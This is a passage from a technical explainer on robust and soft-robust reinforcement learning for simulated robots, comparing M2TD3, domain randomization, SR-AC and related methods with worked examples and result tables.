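M2TD3 keeps several candidates because a single one can get stuck at a local minimum, a setting that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall. Suppose that a number x between 0 and 1 describes a robot's gait. Its return is 100(1 − x) on ice and 100x on rubber. On concrete, where the friction lies between the two, it is always 120. The best minimax gait is x = 0.5, with a worst-case return of 50. (These numbers are invented.)

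A single candidate that starts on ice stays there because the return rises toward concrete. Training against it pushes x to 0, and the algorithm then reports a worst-case return of 100 even though the robot scores 0 on rubber. Moving the candidate to rubber then would only reverse the problem, since training would push x to 1 and the robot would fail on ice. With one candidate on ice and another on rubber, the algorithm always trains against whichever has the lower return, and x stays near 0.5.

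In one of the HalfCheetah tasks, the worst setting changed during training. Friction could range from 0.1 to 4.0, and the value that gave the lowest return was near 0.1, 0.5 or 4.0 at different times. M2TD3 selected candidates near both ends of this range early on and near 0.5 in the middle of training.

Tanabe and colleagues measured the effect of extra candidates on InvertedPendulum 1, where a cart balances a pole of uncertain mass. Policies trained with one candidate had a worst-case return of 577, compared with 822 for five candidates and 907 for ten. Without the rule that replaces rarely selected candidates, the return with five candidates dropped to 541. Removing the rule about candidates that are too close together did not lower the return. The standard errors range from 88 to 145, so the difference between one candidate and ten is reasonably convincing, but the difference between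 five and ten is not. These figures come from one simple task, and an adversary has many more places to get stuck when a robot has three uncertain parameters.

### Results on 19 tasks

The main experiments of Tanabe and colleagues used six robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, each with one to three uncertain parameters, all of them masses or friction coefficients. The number after each task's name below shows how many parameters are uncertain. The ranges are wide. For example, the pole's mass on InvertedPendulum 1 runs from 1 to 31, while its standard value is 4.9.

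The experiments used ten trained policies for each task and method. Each policy ran for 30 episodes at every point on a grid with ten evenly spaced values per parameter. The worst-case return is the lowest mean return on this grid, so it can miss a bad setting between grid points. Domain randomization used TD3 with settings drawn uniformly from the same ranges. The SoftM2TD3 variant trains the policy on a weighted average of the candidates, with more weight on those that have often been the worst.

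| Task | Worst: M2TD3 | Worst: SoftM2TD3 | Worst: domain randomization | Average: M2TD3 | Average: SoftM2TD3 | Average: domain randomization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant 1 | 3,840 | 4,080 | 3,510 | 4,510 | 4,780 | 5,250 |
| Ant 2 | 4,130 | 3,920 | 1,640 | 5,440 | 5,560 | 6,320 |
| Ant 3 | 100 | 70 | −320 | 2,660 | 2,980 | 3,620 |
| HalfCheetah 1 | 3,140 | 3,240 | 3,190 | 3,890 | 4,000 | 5,930 |
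| HalfCheetah 2 | 2,610 | 2,820 | 2,120 | 4,350 | 4,520 | 5,790 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 930 | 1,530 | 1,090 | 3,790 | 4,020 | 5,540 |
| Hopper 1 | 621 | 598 | 528 | 2,680 | 2,670 | 2,570 |
| Hopper 2 | 533 | 579 | 468 | 2,510 | 2,260 | 1,890 |
| Hopper 3 | 284 | 198 | 210 | 850 | 790 | 1,500 |
| HumanoidStandup 1 | 93,300 | 94,900 | 96,800 | 108,000 | 103,000 | 112,000 |
| HumanoidStandup 2 | 65,000 | 79,400 | 73,100 | 97,000 | 107,000 | 106,000 |
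| HumanoidStandup 3 | 62,000 | 59,900 | 54,100 | 109,000 | 104,000 | 104,000 |
| InvertedPendulum 1 | 822 | 653 | 318 | 966 | 917 | 932 |
| InvertedPendulum 2 | 356 | 136 | 57 | 613 | 626 | 918 |
| Walker 1 | 2,830 | 3,020 | 2,190 | 3,700 | 3,510 | 3,590 |
| Walker 2 | 3,140 | 2,640 | 2,310 | 4,720 | 4,370 | 4,540 |
| Walker 3 | 1,940 | 2,000 | 1,320 | 4,270 | 4,210 | 4,480 |
| Small HalfCheetah 1 | 5,270 | 5,070 | 6,760 | 6,000 | 6,040 | 8,110 |
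| Small Hopper 1 | 2,880 | 2,230 | 3,420 | 2,960 | 2,440 | 3,440 |

The benefit of searching for the worst setting is clearest on InvertedPendulum 1. M2TD3 and domain randomization have similar average returns there, 966 and 932, but their worst-case returns are 822 and 318. The policy from domain randomization balanced most poles well but failed on the lightest ones, which barely lowered its average.

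M2TD3 had better worst-case performance than domain randomization on 13 of the 19 tasks and worse on the other six. Many of these gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs. If we count only gaps larger than two combined standard errors, M2TD3 is better on seven tasks, domain randomization is better on one, and the other 11 show no clear difference. SoftM2TD3 had better worst-case performance than domain randomization on 15 tasks, although Tanabe and colleagues designed it for better average performance. Its average was higher than M2TD3's on only nine tasks.

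How much this protection reduces average return depends heavily on the task. On Ant 2, M2TD3 lost 880 points of average return and gained 2,490 in the worst case, a tradeoff many designers would accept. On HalfCheetah 1, it lost 2,040 points of average return with no worst-case gain.

Domain randomization's clear win over M2TD3 was on Small HalfCheetah 1, with a worst-case return of 6,760 against 5,270. An exact minimax policy would have the highest possible worst-case return, so M2TD3 must have fallen well short of one. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that optimizing a minimum is less stable than optimizing an average. When returns vary little across the uncertainty set, a policy with a high average also has a high minimum, and domain randomization, the simpler method, finds it more reliably.

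Small Hopper 1 supports this explanation. TD3 trained only at the standard friction had a worst-case return of 2,840, almost the same as M2TD3's 2,880. This task differs from Hopper 1 only in its upper limit on friction, which is 2.0 instead of 3.0. Lowering the limit raised M2TD3's worst-case return from 621 to 2,880. On this robot, the choice of friction range affected the worst case far more than the choice of algorithm.

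Tanabe and colleagues also adapted RARL to choose one constant setting instead of applying forces. This version's worst-case return was lower than domain randomization's on 18 of the 19 tasks. Part of the gap comes from the training algorithm, since this version used DDPG, the predecessor of TD3. But M2TD3's search method still beat RARL on all 19 tasks when rebuilt on DDPG.

### Making the adversary explore

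In *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) trained a policy on a pendulum task against an adversary that always chose the mass that currently looked worst. The adversary soon picked a small mass and never changed it, so the policy learned to handle that mass and performed poorly with others.

Their algorithm, RH-UCRL, tries to prevent this by making the adversary explore. It learns a model of the robot's dynamics from data, and the model gives a range of plausible next states instead of one prediction. The range is wide where the robot has little experience. In every episode the algorithm makes two choices:

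- The policy is the one with the highest worst-case return if, within the plausible range, the dynamics always turn out favourably.
- The adversary is the one that lowers this policy's return the most if, within the same range, the dynamics always turn out unfavourably.

The robot then runs with both, and the new data narrow the range. Pessimistic estimates lead the adversary to choose disturbances whose effects are still uncertain, because those might be the most harmful. If they prove harmless, the range shrinks and the adversary chooses others. At the end, the algorithm returns the policy that had the best pessimistic estimate.

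Curi and colleagues prove that, with high probability and after enough episodes, this policy's worst-case return is within any chosen margin of the best possible. The proof assumes that the model's ranges contain the true dynamics and that the algorithm can solve the minimax problem for any given dynamics, which is difficult for RARL and M2TD3. In practice RH-UCRL also approximates the solution with gradient steps on neural networks, so the guarantee does not cover the policies in the experiments.

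The guarantee also requires a very large number of episodes, which grows with C²ᴴ, where H is the number of steps in an episode and C is a constant above 1 that depends on how abruptly the dynamics and the policies can change. Even with C = 1.1 and H = 100, this factor is about 190 million.

RH-UCRL performed much better in experiments than the bound suggests. On each of six simulated robots, RH-UCRL had better worst-case returns after 200 training episodes than RARL had after 1,000, when a newly trained adversary pushed the robots. On the pendulum, it was the only method whose policy still balanced the pole against such an adversary. RARL normally needs far more data, so the comparison mainly shows the methods' data efficiency. In a separate test with altered masses, RH-UCRL's return stayed nearly constant on every robot except the walker.

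Curi and colleagues designed RH-UCRL to learn on a real system without a simulator, so the adversary has to act on that system during training. In their example of a car that learns to brake, this means changing the road surface between or during trials. An engineer can do this on a test track, but deliberately seeking out the most harmful conditions is riskier with real hardware than in simulation.

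### Adversaries that are too strong

An adversary can also be too powerful. If it can push harder than the robot's motors, every policy fails, all returns are about equally low, and the gradient no longer shows how to improve. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable. The designer therefore has to choose a maximum force in RARL, much as the designer of an uncertainty set has to choose a range. A limit in newtons is harder to relate to a plausible error in friction or mass than a range for those parameters is.

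Letting the adversary change its mind too often has a similar effect. M3DDPG, an algorithm that other researchers built for settings with several agents, trains its critic to satisfy

Q(s, a, w) ≈ r + γ · min over w′ of Q(s′, π(s′), w′)

In M3DDPG, the adversary may choose a new setting w′ at every step, as in effect it does in the rectangular model, whereas M2TD3 keeps w fixed. Tanabe and colleagues compared M3DDPG with the DDPG version of M2TD3, which had a higher worst-case return on 17 of 19 tasks. On HalfCheetah 1, it scored 2,240 and M3DDPG scored −130. They conclude that M3DDPG is too conservative for robots whose parameters stay constant during an episode.

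Lutter, Mannor and colleagues, in *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, likewise note that an unrestricted adversary would prevent the policy from learning the task. Their algorithm, robust fitted value iteration, avoids the search by computing the adversary's choice with a formula. This requires known equations of motion in which the effect of the motor command is proportional to its size, and a reward that separates into a state term and an action penalty. A neural network represents the value of each state. If making a pendulum slightly heavier would lower the value of the state it moves to, the adversary sets the mass to its upper limit, and otherwise to its lower limit. The formula uses only the local slope, so it can choose the wrong limit when a parameter's effect reverses within its range.

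Lutter, Belousov and colleagues (2021) give a longer account of the method in *Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies*, where they allow each physical parameter to be up to 15 percent off. The algorithm can also disturb the state, the motor commands and the sensor readings, each within its own limit. They expect that a single adversary with a budget large enough to cover all of these errors would make the policy too conservative. They also randomly vary the strength of the state, motor and sensor disturbances during training, so that the policy does not overfit to one worst case and still has a chance to discover good actions.

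They then tested policies trained in simulation on a physical cart with a pole and a physical Furuta pendulum, which hangs from a motor-driven rotating arm. The policies had to swing up and balance the pendulums with extra weights attached. On the unaltered simulated system, robust fitted value iteration earned almost the same reward as its non-robust version and the standard deep reinforcement learning policies. With altered masses on the real machines, it was more robust than both. The robust policy used stronger motor commands whenever the pendulum strayed from its path, so preparing for the worst case did not make this policy more cautious.

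## How soft-robust objectives select a policy

A minimax policy can give up a lot of return under likely conditions to protect against very unlikely ones, as in the example of the slow robot and the icy floor. In *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient*, Derman, Mann and colleagues (2018) aimed to reduce this caution by averaging over the uncertainty set instead of taking the minimum. They illustrate the idea with a choice between three careers: a startup that may make a fortune or go bankrupt, teaching, which carries almost no risk but pays little, and an option in between.

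The first experiment by Derman and colleagues reduces this to a single choice among three options, which all succeed with the same unknown probability. That probability may be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8, and the best guess is 0.8. One set of weights puts 47 percent on the lowest value and gives an average success probability of 0.368. The expected returns below follow from the rewards the paper lists.

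| Option | Reward for success | Reward for failure | Expected return at 0.8 (best guess) | At 0.368 (average) | At 0.1 (worst) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Startup | 100,000 | −100,000 | 60,000 | −26,400 | −80,000 |
| Intermediate | 5,000 | −100 | 3,980 | 1,777 | 410 |
| Teaching | 2,000 | 0 | 1,600 | 736 | 200 |

The nominal objective selects the startup, and the soft-robust objective selects the intermediate option. An exact minimax objective also selects the intermediate option, because teaching is best only when the probability of success is below about 3 percent. The robust agent in the experiment earned less than the soft-robust one, which suggests that it chose teaching. If so, the agent was more cautious than its objective required, and the experiment overstates how much reward is lost by using minimax.

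The objective J̄(π) is the soft-robust score from the icy-floor example, except that Derman and colleagues measure J as average reward per step over an endless run. They write ω for the probability distribution over kernels. If ω puts all its weight on one kernel, the objective becomes the nominal objective. Moving weight toward harmful kernels makes the selected policy more cautious.

### One distribution or several

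The idea comes from earlier work in which an adversary chooses among distributions. In *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor (2010) consider a designer who knows something about the probabilities but not their exact values. The designer specifies nested sets of parameters, each with a confidence level, and the policy maximizes expected reward under the worst distribution consistent with those sets and confidence levels.

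In the icy-floor example, suppose the designer will say only that at least 97 percent of days are dry or damp. For the fast policy, the worst distribution consistent with that claim is 97 percent damp and 3 percent icy, which gives an expected value of 0.97 × 60 − 0.03 × 500 = 43.2. The same calculation gives 77.0 for the medium policy and 39.7 for the slow one, so this objective selects the medium policy without requiring an exact probability of ice.

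Xu and Mannor show that their problem reduces to a standard robust MDP, which is solvable in polynomial time under mild conditions. Yu and Xu's *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends the method to sets that don't overlap and to constraints on means and variances. This helps when the likely values form separate clusters, as the masses of parts from two suppliers might. If the designer knows only which parameters are possible, the problem becomes the ordinary minimax one. If the designer allows just one distribution, the adversary has no choice left and the problem becomes the soft-robust one of Derman and colleagues, so the policy has no protection against an error in ω.

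Other researchers use "soft-robust" for a softened version of the worst case. In *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020) maximize a weighted blend of the average return over all models and the average return over the worst fraction of them. SoftM2TD3, the variant that Tanabe and colleagues tested, averages over candidate worst settings. In both methods, which settings count most depends on where the policy does badly, whereas ω in Derman and colleagues' objective stays the same however the policy performs.

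### SR-AC step by step

SR-AC, short for soft-robust actor-critic, is the algorithm that Derman and colleagues propose for their objective. Before training, it averages the kernels into one:

P̄(s′ | s, a) = average of P(s′ | s, a) over kernels P drawn from ω

The actor is the policy. The critic estimates V(s), which measures how much more reward the robot can expect from state s onward than from a typical state. Training repeats these steps:

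1. Draw an action from the policy, run it in the nominal model, and observe the reward r and the next state.
2. Move Ĵ, a running estimate of the average reward, slightly toward r.
3. Compute the error δ = r − Ĵ + Σ P̄(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) − V(s), where the sum is over next states s′.
4. Raise the critic's estimate V(s) if δ is positive, and lower it if δ is negative.
5. Make the action more likely if δ is positive, and less likely if δ is negative.

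The uncertainty enters only in step 3, where SR-AC uses the average value of all the states that the robot might have reached under P̄, rather than the value of the state it actually reached, as an ordinary actor-critic algorithm would. The robot still acts only in the nominal model, so it practises only in states that it reaches with, say, a pole of the nominal length.

Derman and colleagues prove that SR-AC converges with probability 1 to the neighbourhood of a local maximum of J̄. The neighbourhood can be arbitrarily small if the critic's approximation errors bias the policy's updates little enough. The proof requires a finite number of states, a critic that is a weighted sum of fixed features, and step sizes that shrink toward zero, with the actor's shrinking faster. It also requires that the robot can get from any state to any other under every kernel and every policy. A robot that can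 break permanently doesn't meet this condition unless it restarts after each failure.

A local maximum may not be the best policy overall. The theorem also does not cover the experiments, because they used constant step sizes and two of the three replaced the simple critic with a neural network.

The algorithm also does not match its proof. In the proof, Ĵ converges to J̄(π), but if the rewards in step 2 come from the nominal model, their running average converges to the nominal average reward. These two values are equal only in special cases, for example when the nominal model is the same as the averaged one.

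### Averaging returns and averaging dynamics

SR-AC can use a single averaged kernel because Derman and colleagues derive the equality

average of J(π, P) over ω = J(π, P̄)

A designer can run each kernel separately and average the results, or average the kernels first and run the mixture. The two methods can give different results if the parameter setting stays fixed.

Take a chain with two states and no choices. The robot leaves state 2 with probability 0.5 at each step. It leaves state 1 with probability 0.1 under one kernel and 0.9 under the other, and the two kernels are equally likely. It earns 1 per step in state 1 and nothing in state 2, so its average reward is the long-run share of time in state 1. If a is the probability of leaving state 1 and b the probability of leaving state 2, that share is b/(a + b):

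- Under the first kernel: 0.5/(0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.833
- Under the second kernel: 0.5/(0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.357
- Average of the two: 0.595
- Under the averaged kernel: 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5

Averaging the returns can select a different policy from averaging the kernels. Suppose a second policy earns 0.55 per step under either kernel. The first policy has the higher average return, at 0.595, but the second earns more under the averaged kernel.

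This chain meets the conditions that Derman and colleagues state for their result. The discrepancy arises because their proof averages the probability of moving to a state and the value of that state separately, then multiplies the two averages, instead of averaging the product. If the robot can come back, the probability and the value are not independent, because the value of the next state depends on the same unknown probability as the move.

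Derman and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that they treat repeated visits to a state as visits to different states, each with its own draw from ω. Under this assumption, the equality holds. The robot leaves state 1 with an average probability of 0.5 at every step, and 0.5 is the correct share. SR-AC therefore optimizes for an environment that draws new parameters at every step. The terminology obscures this because Derman and colleagues call their representation the "stationary model", while Yu and Xu use that name for parameters that stay fixed.

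According to Yu and Xu, the corresponding result for problems of finite length assumes that each state belongs to only one stage, so the robot never returns to it, and that the parameters of different states are independent. A shared friction coefficient violates the second assumption even for a robot that never retraces its path, because a slippery first metre makes a slippery second metre more likely.

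### Three slips in a row

The averaged kernel is most misleading about dangers that build up over several steps. Suppose the floor is icy on 1 percent of days, and on ice the robot slips with probability 0.9 at each step. On other days it never slips. The averaged kernel has a slip probability of 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 at every step, every day.

| Over three steps | Floor fixed for the day | Averaged kernel |
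| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of slips | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Probability of at least one slip | 0.00999 | 0.0268 |
| Probability of three slips | 0.00729 | 0.00000073 |

Both models produce the same number of slips on average, but the averaged kernel spreads them over many crossings. It makes three slips in a row 10,000 times less likely than they really are. Checking individual steps would not reveal the problem, because the slip probability at any given step is correct.

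Suppose now that going fast earns 10 more than going slowly, that only a fast robot can slip, and that three slips in a row tip it over, with a penalty of 5,000. With a fixed floor, the expected penalty from tipping is about 36, so going slowly has the higher average return. Under the averaged kernel the expected penalty is 0.004, so training selects the fast policy.

The error can also go the other way. If a single slip ends the crossing with a loss of 500, the expected loss is 5.0 with a fixed floor and 13.4 under the averaged kernel. Training on the averaged kernel then selects the slow policy, even though the fast one has the higher average return. Averaging the dynamics removes the correlation between slips, which can make a policy bolder or more cautious depending on whether the damage comes from one slip or several.

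### Drawing whole settings

Domain randomization keeps this connection, because an icy episode is icy throughout. In the slip example, about one in 137 episodes of three fast steps has three slips in a row, compared with about one in 1.4 million if the simulator ran the averaged kernel.

The usual gradient estimate from many such episodes points, on average, in the direction that raises the average return over settings, so the method needs no averaged kernel and no formula for J̄. The distribution from which the designer draws the settings serves as ω. For instance, drawing friction uniformly between 0.1 and 3.0 gives intervals of equal width equal weight, whether or not real floors are distributed that way.

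Sampling gives the right objective, but finding the best policy remains hard. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (Su and Petrik, 2024) studies the same average for a finite list of fixed models. Su and Petrik consider only policies that depend on the current state and time step, because policies that also use the history are harder to implement and analyse. The problem is still NP-hard, and they caution that policy gradient methods, which find the optimum in ordinary tabular MDPs, cannot be expected to find it here.

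Using the averaged kernel turns this problem into an ordinary MDP. Su and Petrik describe this as the simplest approximation, known as the Mean Value Problem. The older WSU algorithm does better by storing a separate value for each model. It works backward in time and chooses the action with the highest average value, weighted by the models' initial probabilities.

Those weights do not account for evidence from the current state. In the slip example, a robot that has just slipped must be on ice, but WSU would still give ice a weight of 0.01 in that state. Su and Petrik's algorithm, CADP, calculates how likely each combination of model and state is under the current policy, uses these probabilities as weights to improve the policy, then repeats both steps. The return never falls from one round to the next, and the algorithm ends at a local maximum. Su and Petrik prove that CADP never does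 worse than WSU, and it did substantially better than existing methods on several benchmark problems. They analyse it only for problems small enough to store a table of states.

Lobo and colleagues found that averaging the dynamics also leads to overestimated returns. They generated random problems with five states and three actions, gave each method 100 observed transitions, and compared the return it predicted for its own policy with the true return. Treating the observed frequencies as exact produced a large overestimate, and solving the averaged kernel reduced it only slightly. Averaging the returns over fixed models removed it, consistent with a theorem they prove. The theorem concerns the average over many problems and assumes that the designer's prior distribution is correct, as it was in this test.

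### Poles and pendulums

Derman and colleagues tested their method on two control tasks besides the career choice. In the first, a cart has to balance a pole for 200 steps and earns a reward of 1 per step. They drew five pole lengths from a normal distribution around the nominal length of 0.3. They drew the weights of ω from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a standard way to generate random weights that add up to 1, so the weights do not represent how common each length is. Three agents trained on the nominal pole using versions of DQN, an algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action.

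The non-robust agent did well near the nominal pole length and worse at extreme lengths, while the robust agent's reward stayed stable. The soft-robust agent beat the robust one near the nominal length and the non-robust one on longer poles. With a different random draw of the weights, though, it performed much like the robust agent. Derman and colleagues present this sensitivity as flexibility, since a designer can adjust the weights to make the agent more or less cautious. This sensitivity also means the balance in their main result depends on the weights they happened to draw.

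The second task was to swing up a pendulum and keep it upright. They drew ten masses around a nominal mass of 2, trained the agents with versions of DDPG, and tested each agent for 800 episodes per mass. Because the results varied so much between episodes, they reported only the best 200-episode average. By this measure, the soft-robust agent was less sensitive to changes in mass than the non-robust agent and performed better than the robust one.

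The score measures how well each agent can do at a given mass, but not how often it drops the pendulum, so an agent that failed in 600 of the 800 episodes could have matched the score of one that never failed. This is a serious weakness in a test of robustness, where failures are the main thing to measure. The cart-pole results are more informative, although they come from one simple task and at most five sampled lengths.

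### Soft-robust training at a larger scale

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) added robust and soft-robust critics to MPO, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions, and compared the versions after training each on nine simulated control tasks. Each task's uncertainty set contained three altered simulators, such as three with different pole lengths.

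As in SR-AC, the agent acts only in the nominal simulator. At each step, the algorithm computes where the same action would have led in each of the three altered simulators. The robust critic uses the lowest of the three estimated values, and the soft-robust critic uses their mean. Taking the mean at every step again amounts to solving the problem under the averaged kernel, as if the pole's length could change from one step to the next.

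Mankowitz and colleagues tested the agents in three altered simulators not used in training. The soft-robust agent beat the non-robust one on every task except Cheetah, but it did not beat the robust (minimax) agent. On the pole and pendulum tasks, they also tested the agents over a wider range of alterations, starting from the nominal simulator. In the nominal simulator, the robust and soft-robust agents were competitive with the non-robust one. Minimax training therefore sacrificed little performance in ordinary conditions, which weakens the case for the soft-robust objective on these two tasks. As the alterations grew, the soft-robust agent's performance declined, while the robust agent continued to outperform the non-robust one.

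Training the non-robust agent for three times as many episodes did not help, so the advantage of the robust and soft-robust agents does not come simply from seeing more simulated outcomes. Mankowitz and colleagues also trained an agent by domain randomization, with three copies of the robot each acting in one of the altered simulators. On both the pole and the pendulum, this agent did significantly worse than the robust and soft-robust agents. The researchers' explanation is that domain randomization adds more varied data, while soft-robust training is a milder form of adversarial training.

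That explanation is doubtful for the soft-robust agent, because there is no adversary when the critic uses a plain mean. The comparison also changed several things at once, including whether the agent practised in the altered simulators or the nominal one, and whether the dynamics stayed fixed during training or in effect changed at every step.

The pendulum's arm was 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 metres long in the uncertainty set, and 1.5, 1.6 or 1.7 metres in the test. Domain randomization trains for a high average return over the settings it samples, but the test used longer arms that it never sampled. The results are evidence that a soft-robust critic can extrapolate better on two simple tasks, though they don't show which method achieves the higher average return over the designer's own distribution. When Mankowitz and colleagues replaced the longest training arm with one of 1.3, 1.4 or 2.0 metres,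 performance on the test arms improved as the replacement's length got closer to the test lengths.

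## Why rare dangerous settings receive too little weight

A designer may know that a floor can be icy and still train a robot that crashes on ice. In the icy-floor example, the average objective selects the fast policy, which scores −500 on ice, and small changes to the example make the minimax objective select a policy that also does badly there. The cause can be the averaging, a reward that penalizes crashes too lightly, a sample that happens to contain no ice, an impossible setting that determines the minimax choice in place of ice, or the limits of the uncertainty set. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, training on more ice does little good if the reward barely penalizes a fall.

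### An average counts ice by how often it occurs

Compared with medium, fast earns 15 more points on dry floors, 20 fewer on damp floors and 480 fewer on ice. Multiplying these differences by their probabilities gives +13.5, −1.8 and −4.8, which leaves fast 6.9 points ahead. Because ice is rare, the crash there counts for only about a third as much as the small gain in speed on dry floors.

Let x be the probability of ice, keep damp at 0.09 and let dry make up the rest. The average returns are then:

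- Fast: 96.4 − 600x
- Medium: 84.55 − 105x
- Slow: 40 − 10x

Medium beats fast when x, the probability of ice, exceeds 11.85/495, or about 2.4 percent, and slow beats medium above about 47 percent. If the probability of ice stays at 1 percent, medium beats fast only if fast scores below −1,190 on ice, more than twice the loss in the table.

Engineers still use this objective. For example, *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores a controller by its average return over a family of simulated powertrains. In *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) accept averaging where engineers can check that good average performance in training carries over to the real system. They consider it unacceptable where safety or regulation requires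 good performance in conditions that carry little weight in the average, and engineers can't test enough to be sure of that performance.

Training can neglect a rare setting even when no trade-off between settings exists. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that receive the setting, such as the ground's friction, as an input. Such a policy can go slowly on ice without going slowly anywhere else. The policy with the highest average return would therefore be safe in every survivable setting with nonzero probability. Trained networks still fail in some of these settings, because training includes few episodes from rare settings. Difficulty has a similar effect. In an example from the paper, a car trains on weather drawn uniformly, but it learns more slowly in snowstorms than in sunshine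 and so ends up driving worse in them.

Their experiments come close to isolating this problem, because all the methods compared used the same training algorithm and a reward of −1 for a failure but chose the training settings differently. Their own method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE), spends extra episodes on settings that no policy has yet survived, and on survivable ones that the current policy handles badly. In a driving task, a few starting positions require the car to overtake through a tight gap. FGE sampled these positions far more often than VDS, a method that favours settings it rates as informative. The FGE policy stayed safe there, while the VDS policy crashed. Without the part of FGE that seeks out unsolved settings, the policy handled significantly fewer settings safely.

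Across the tasks, FGE covered over 50 percent more of the challenging starting conditions than the best existing method. The reward did not include progress, so the other methods cannot have failed because the crash penalty was too low relative to progress. But the researchers counted a setting as survivable only if at least one of the tested methods survived it, so the true coverage could be lower for all of them. They also assumed deterministic dynamics, where one safe run proves that a setting is survivable.

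### A crash that costs too little

Many simulated tasks end the episode when the robot falls and give no further reward. In the cart-pole task that Derman and colleagues used, an agent that drops the pole at step 150 of 200 misses out on about 50 points, whether a real pole would land on a mat or on a person.

Suppose a crash in the floor example merely ends the crossing, so negative returns become 0. Fast now earns 100, 60 and 0 on the three floors, and medium earns 85, 80 and 0. Medium beats fast only when the probability of ice exceeds 79 percent, and it is never the best choice, because slow already overtakes fast at about 63 percent. Training with 10 percent ice, ten times the real amount, would not help, because fast would still average 86.4 and medium 76.05.

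The problem also affects the minimax objective. Fast and medium now have the same worst-case return, 0, although fast actually loses 500 points on ice and medium loses 20. Minimax still selects slow, but if the robot had no slow policy, minimax would rank fast and medium equally.

A reward like the one So and colleagues use goes to the other extreme and counts only failures. If any negative return counts as a failure, the slow policy is the only one that never fails, so even maximizing the average selects it, however rare ice is. But a robot that never left its starting point would score just as well. This reward is acceptable in their tasks, where staying safe is the only goal, but not for a robot that has to deliver a load.

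The argument for this cause uses only arithmetic, and the 79 percent threshold comes from the invented table rather than from measurements on a trained robot. An experimenter could measure the effect by training the same robot several times and changing only the penalty for a fall between runs.

### A sample without ice

Some methods draw a fixed list of settings before training. If ice has a probability of 1 percent, the probability that a list of 50 floors contains no ice is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent. Ice then has a weight of zero instead of 1 percent, and no objective that uses only the list can correct this. Minimax selects medium, which scores −20 on ice, as it did when the designer left ice out of the set.

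If a dangerous setting has a 1 percent probability, it takes 299 independent draws to bring the chance of never sampling it below 5 percent. For a small probability p, the number is roughly 3/p, so a setting that occurs once in 1,000 cases requires about 3,000 draws.

Minimax selects slow if the list contains even one icy floor. With one icy floor among 50, the average still selects fast unless the list also contains at least eight damp floors. With two or more icy floors, the average never selects fast, but only about 9 percent of 50-floor lists contain that many.

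Samples as small as those of Derman and colleagues can easily leave out the dangerous values. If the most dangerous tenth of the possible values causes the trouble, a sample of five pole lengths includes none of them 59 percent of the time, and a sample of ten pendulum masses includes none 35 percent of the time.

Domain randomization draws a new setting for each episode, so if 1 percent of settings are icy, 100,000 episodes include about 1,000 icy ones. Rare settings are easier to miss if the simulator changes settings less often. In an experiment with *GzDRL* (2026), a tool for reinforcement learning in the Gazebo robot simulator, the parameters changed every ten episodes. At that rate, 1,000 episodes cover only 100 settings, and there is a 37 percent chance that none is icy.

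These figures give the chance that a setting is missing from the sample, but they don't measure how a trained policy behaves in that setting. A network may extrapolate, as Mankowitz and colleagues' soft-robust pendulum agent did to longer arms. Extrapolation from dry and damp floors to ice is harder to rely on, because going faster helps on dry floors but causes the crash on ice.

### Settings in which every policy fails

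Now suppose that the uncertainty set contains ice and that the search for the worst setting is exact. Minimax can still ignore ice if the set also contains something worse. Add a floor with no traction at all, on which the robot is lost whatever it does:

| Policy | Dry | Damp | Icy | No traction | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 100 | 60 | −500 | −600 | −600 |
| Medium | 85 | 80 | −20 | −610 | −610 |
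| Slow | 40 | 40 | 30 | −620 | −620 |

Minimax selects fast because it loses 10 fewer points than medium on the new floor. But fast scores −500 on ice, where slow would have scored 30. The new floor might occur once in a million days, but the minimax objective does not use that probability. *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization* (Hiraoka, Imagawa et al., 2019) also criticizes minimax training for adapting a policy to the worst case, however unlikely that case is.

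So and colleagues give the example of a car that starts at high speed in an extreme snowstorm and is certain to lose traction. Because every policy performs equally there, training against that storm teaches the car nothing about driving in ordinary snow, or even in good weather.

Lanier and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a small grid world. The agent stands on a platform surrounded by lava and has 20 steps to find a hidden goal, losing 1 point per step until it does. Stepping into the lava ends the episode and takes away 15 points, even if the goal is there. An adversary chooses where to put the goal and may put it in the lava. In that case, searching the platform scores −20 and jumping into the lava scores about −15, so a minimax agent learns to jump at once, even when the goal is within easy reach on the platform.

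Domain randomization produced the same behaviour, because most of the possible goal positions were in the lava. If a search loses 10 points when the goal is on the platform and 20 when it is in the lava, jumping has the better average once more than half of the goals are in the lava. Impossible settings can therefore also distort an average, but only if they are common in the training distribution. Adding a one-in-a-million floor to the table would lower each average by less than a thousandth of a point.

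Lanier and colleagues repeated the test on three simulated robots, with an adversary that chose how strongly random forces pushed the torso. They trained seven specialist policies at each of 121 points on a grid, or 847 per robot, to find out which pushes a robot could handle at all. Under minimax training, the adversary consistently settled on pushes that no policy could withstand, and the robots failed to learn. When they penalized the adversary for choosing such pushes, training produced policies with high worst-case returns over the pushes a robot could handle.

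Both versions used the same learning algorithm and the same procedure for approximating the game's solution, so the difference in results probably comes from the impossible settings and not from the unstable training that affects other adversarial methods.

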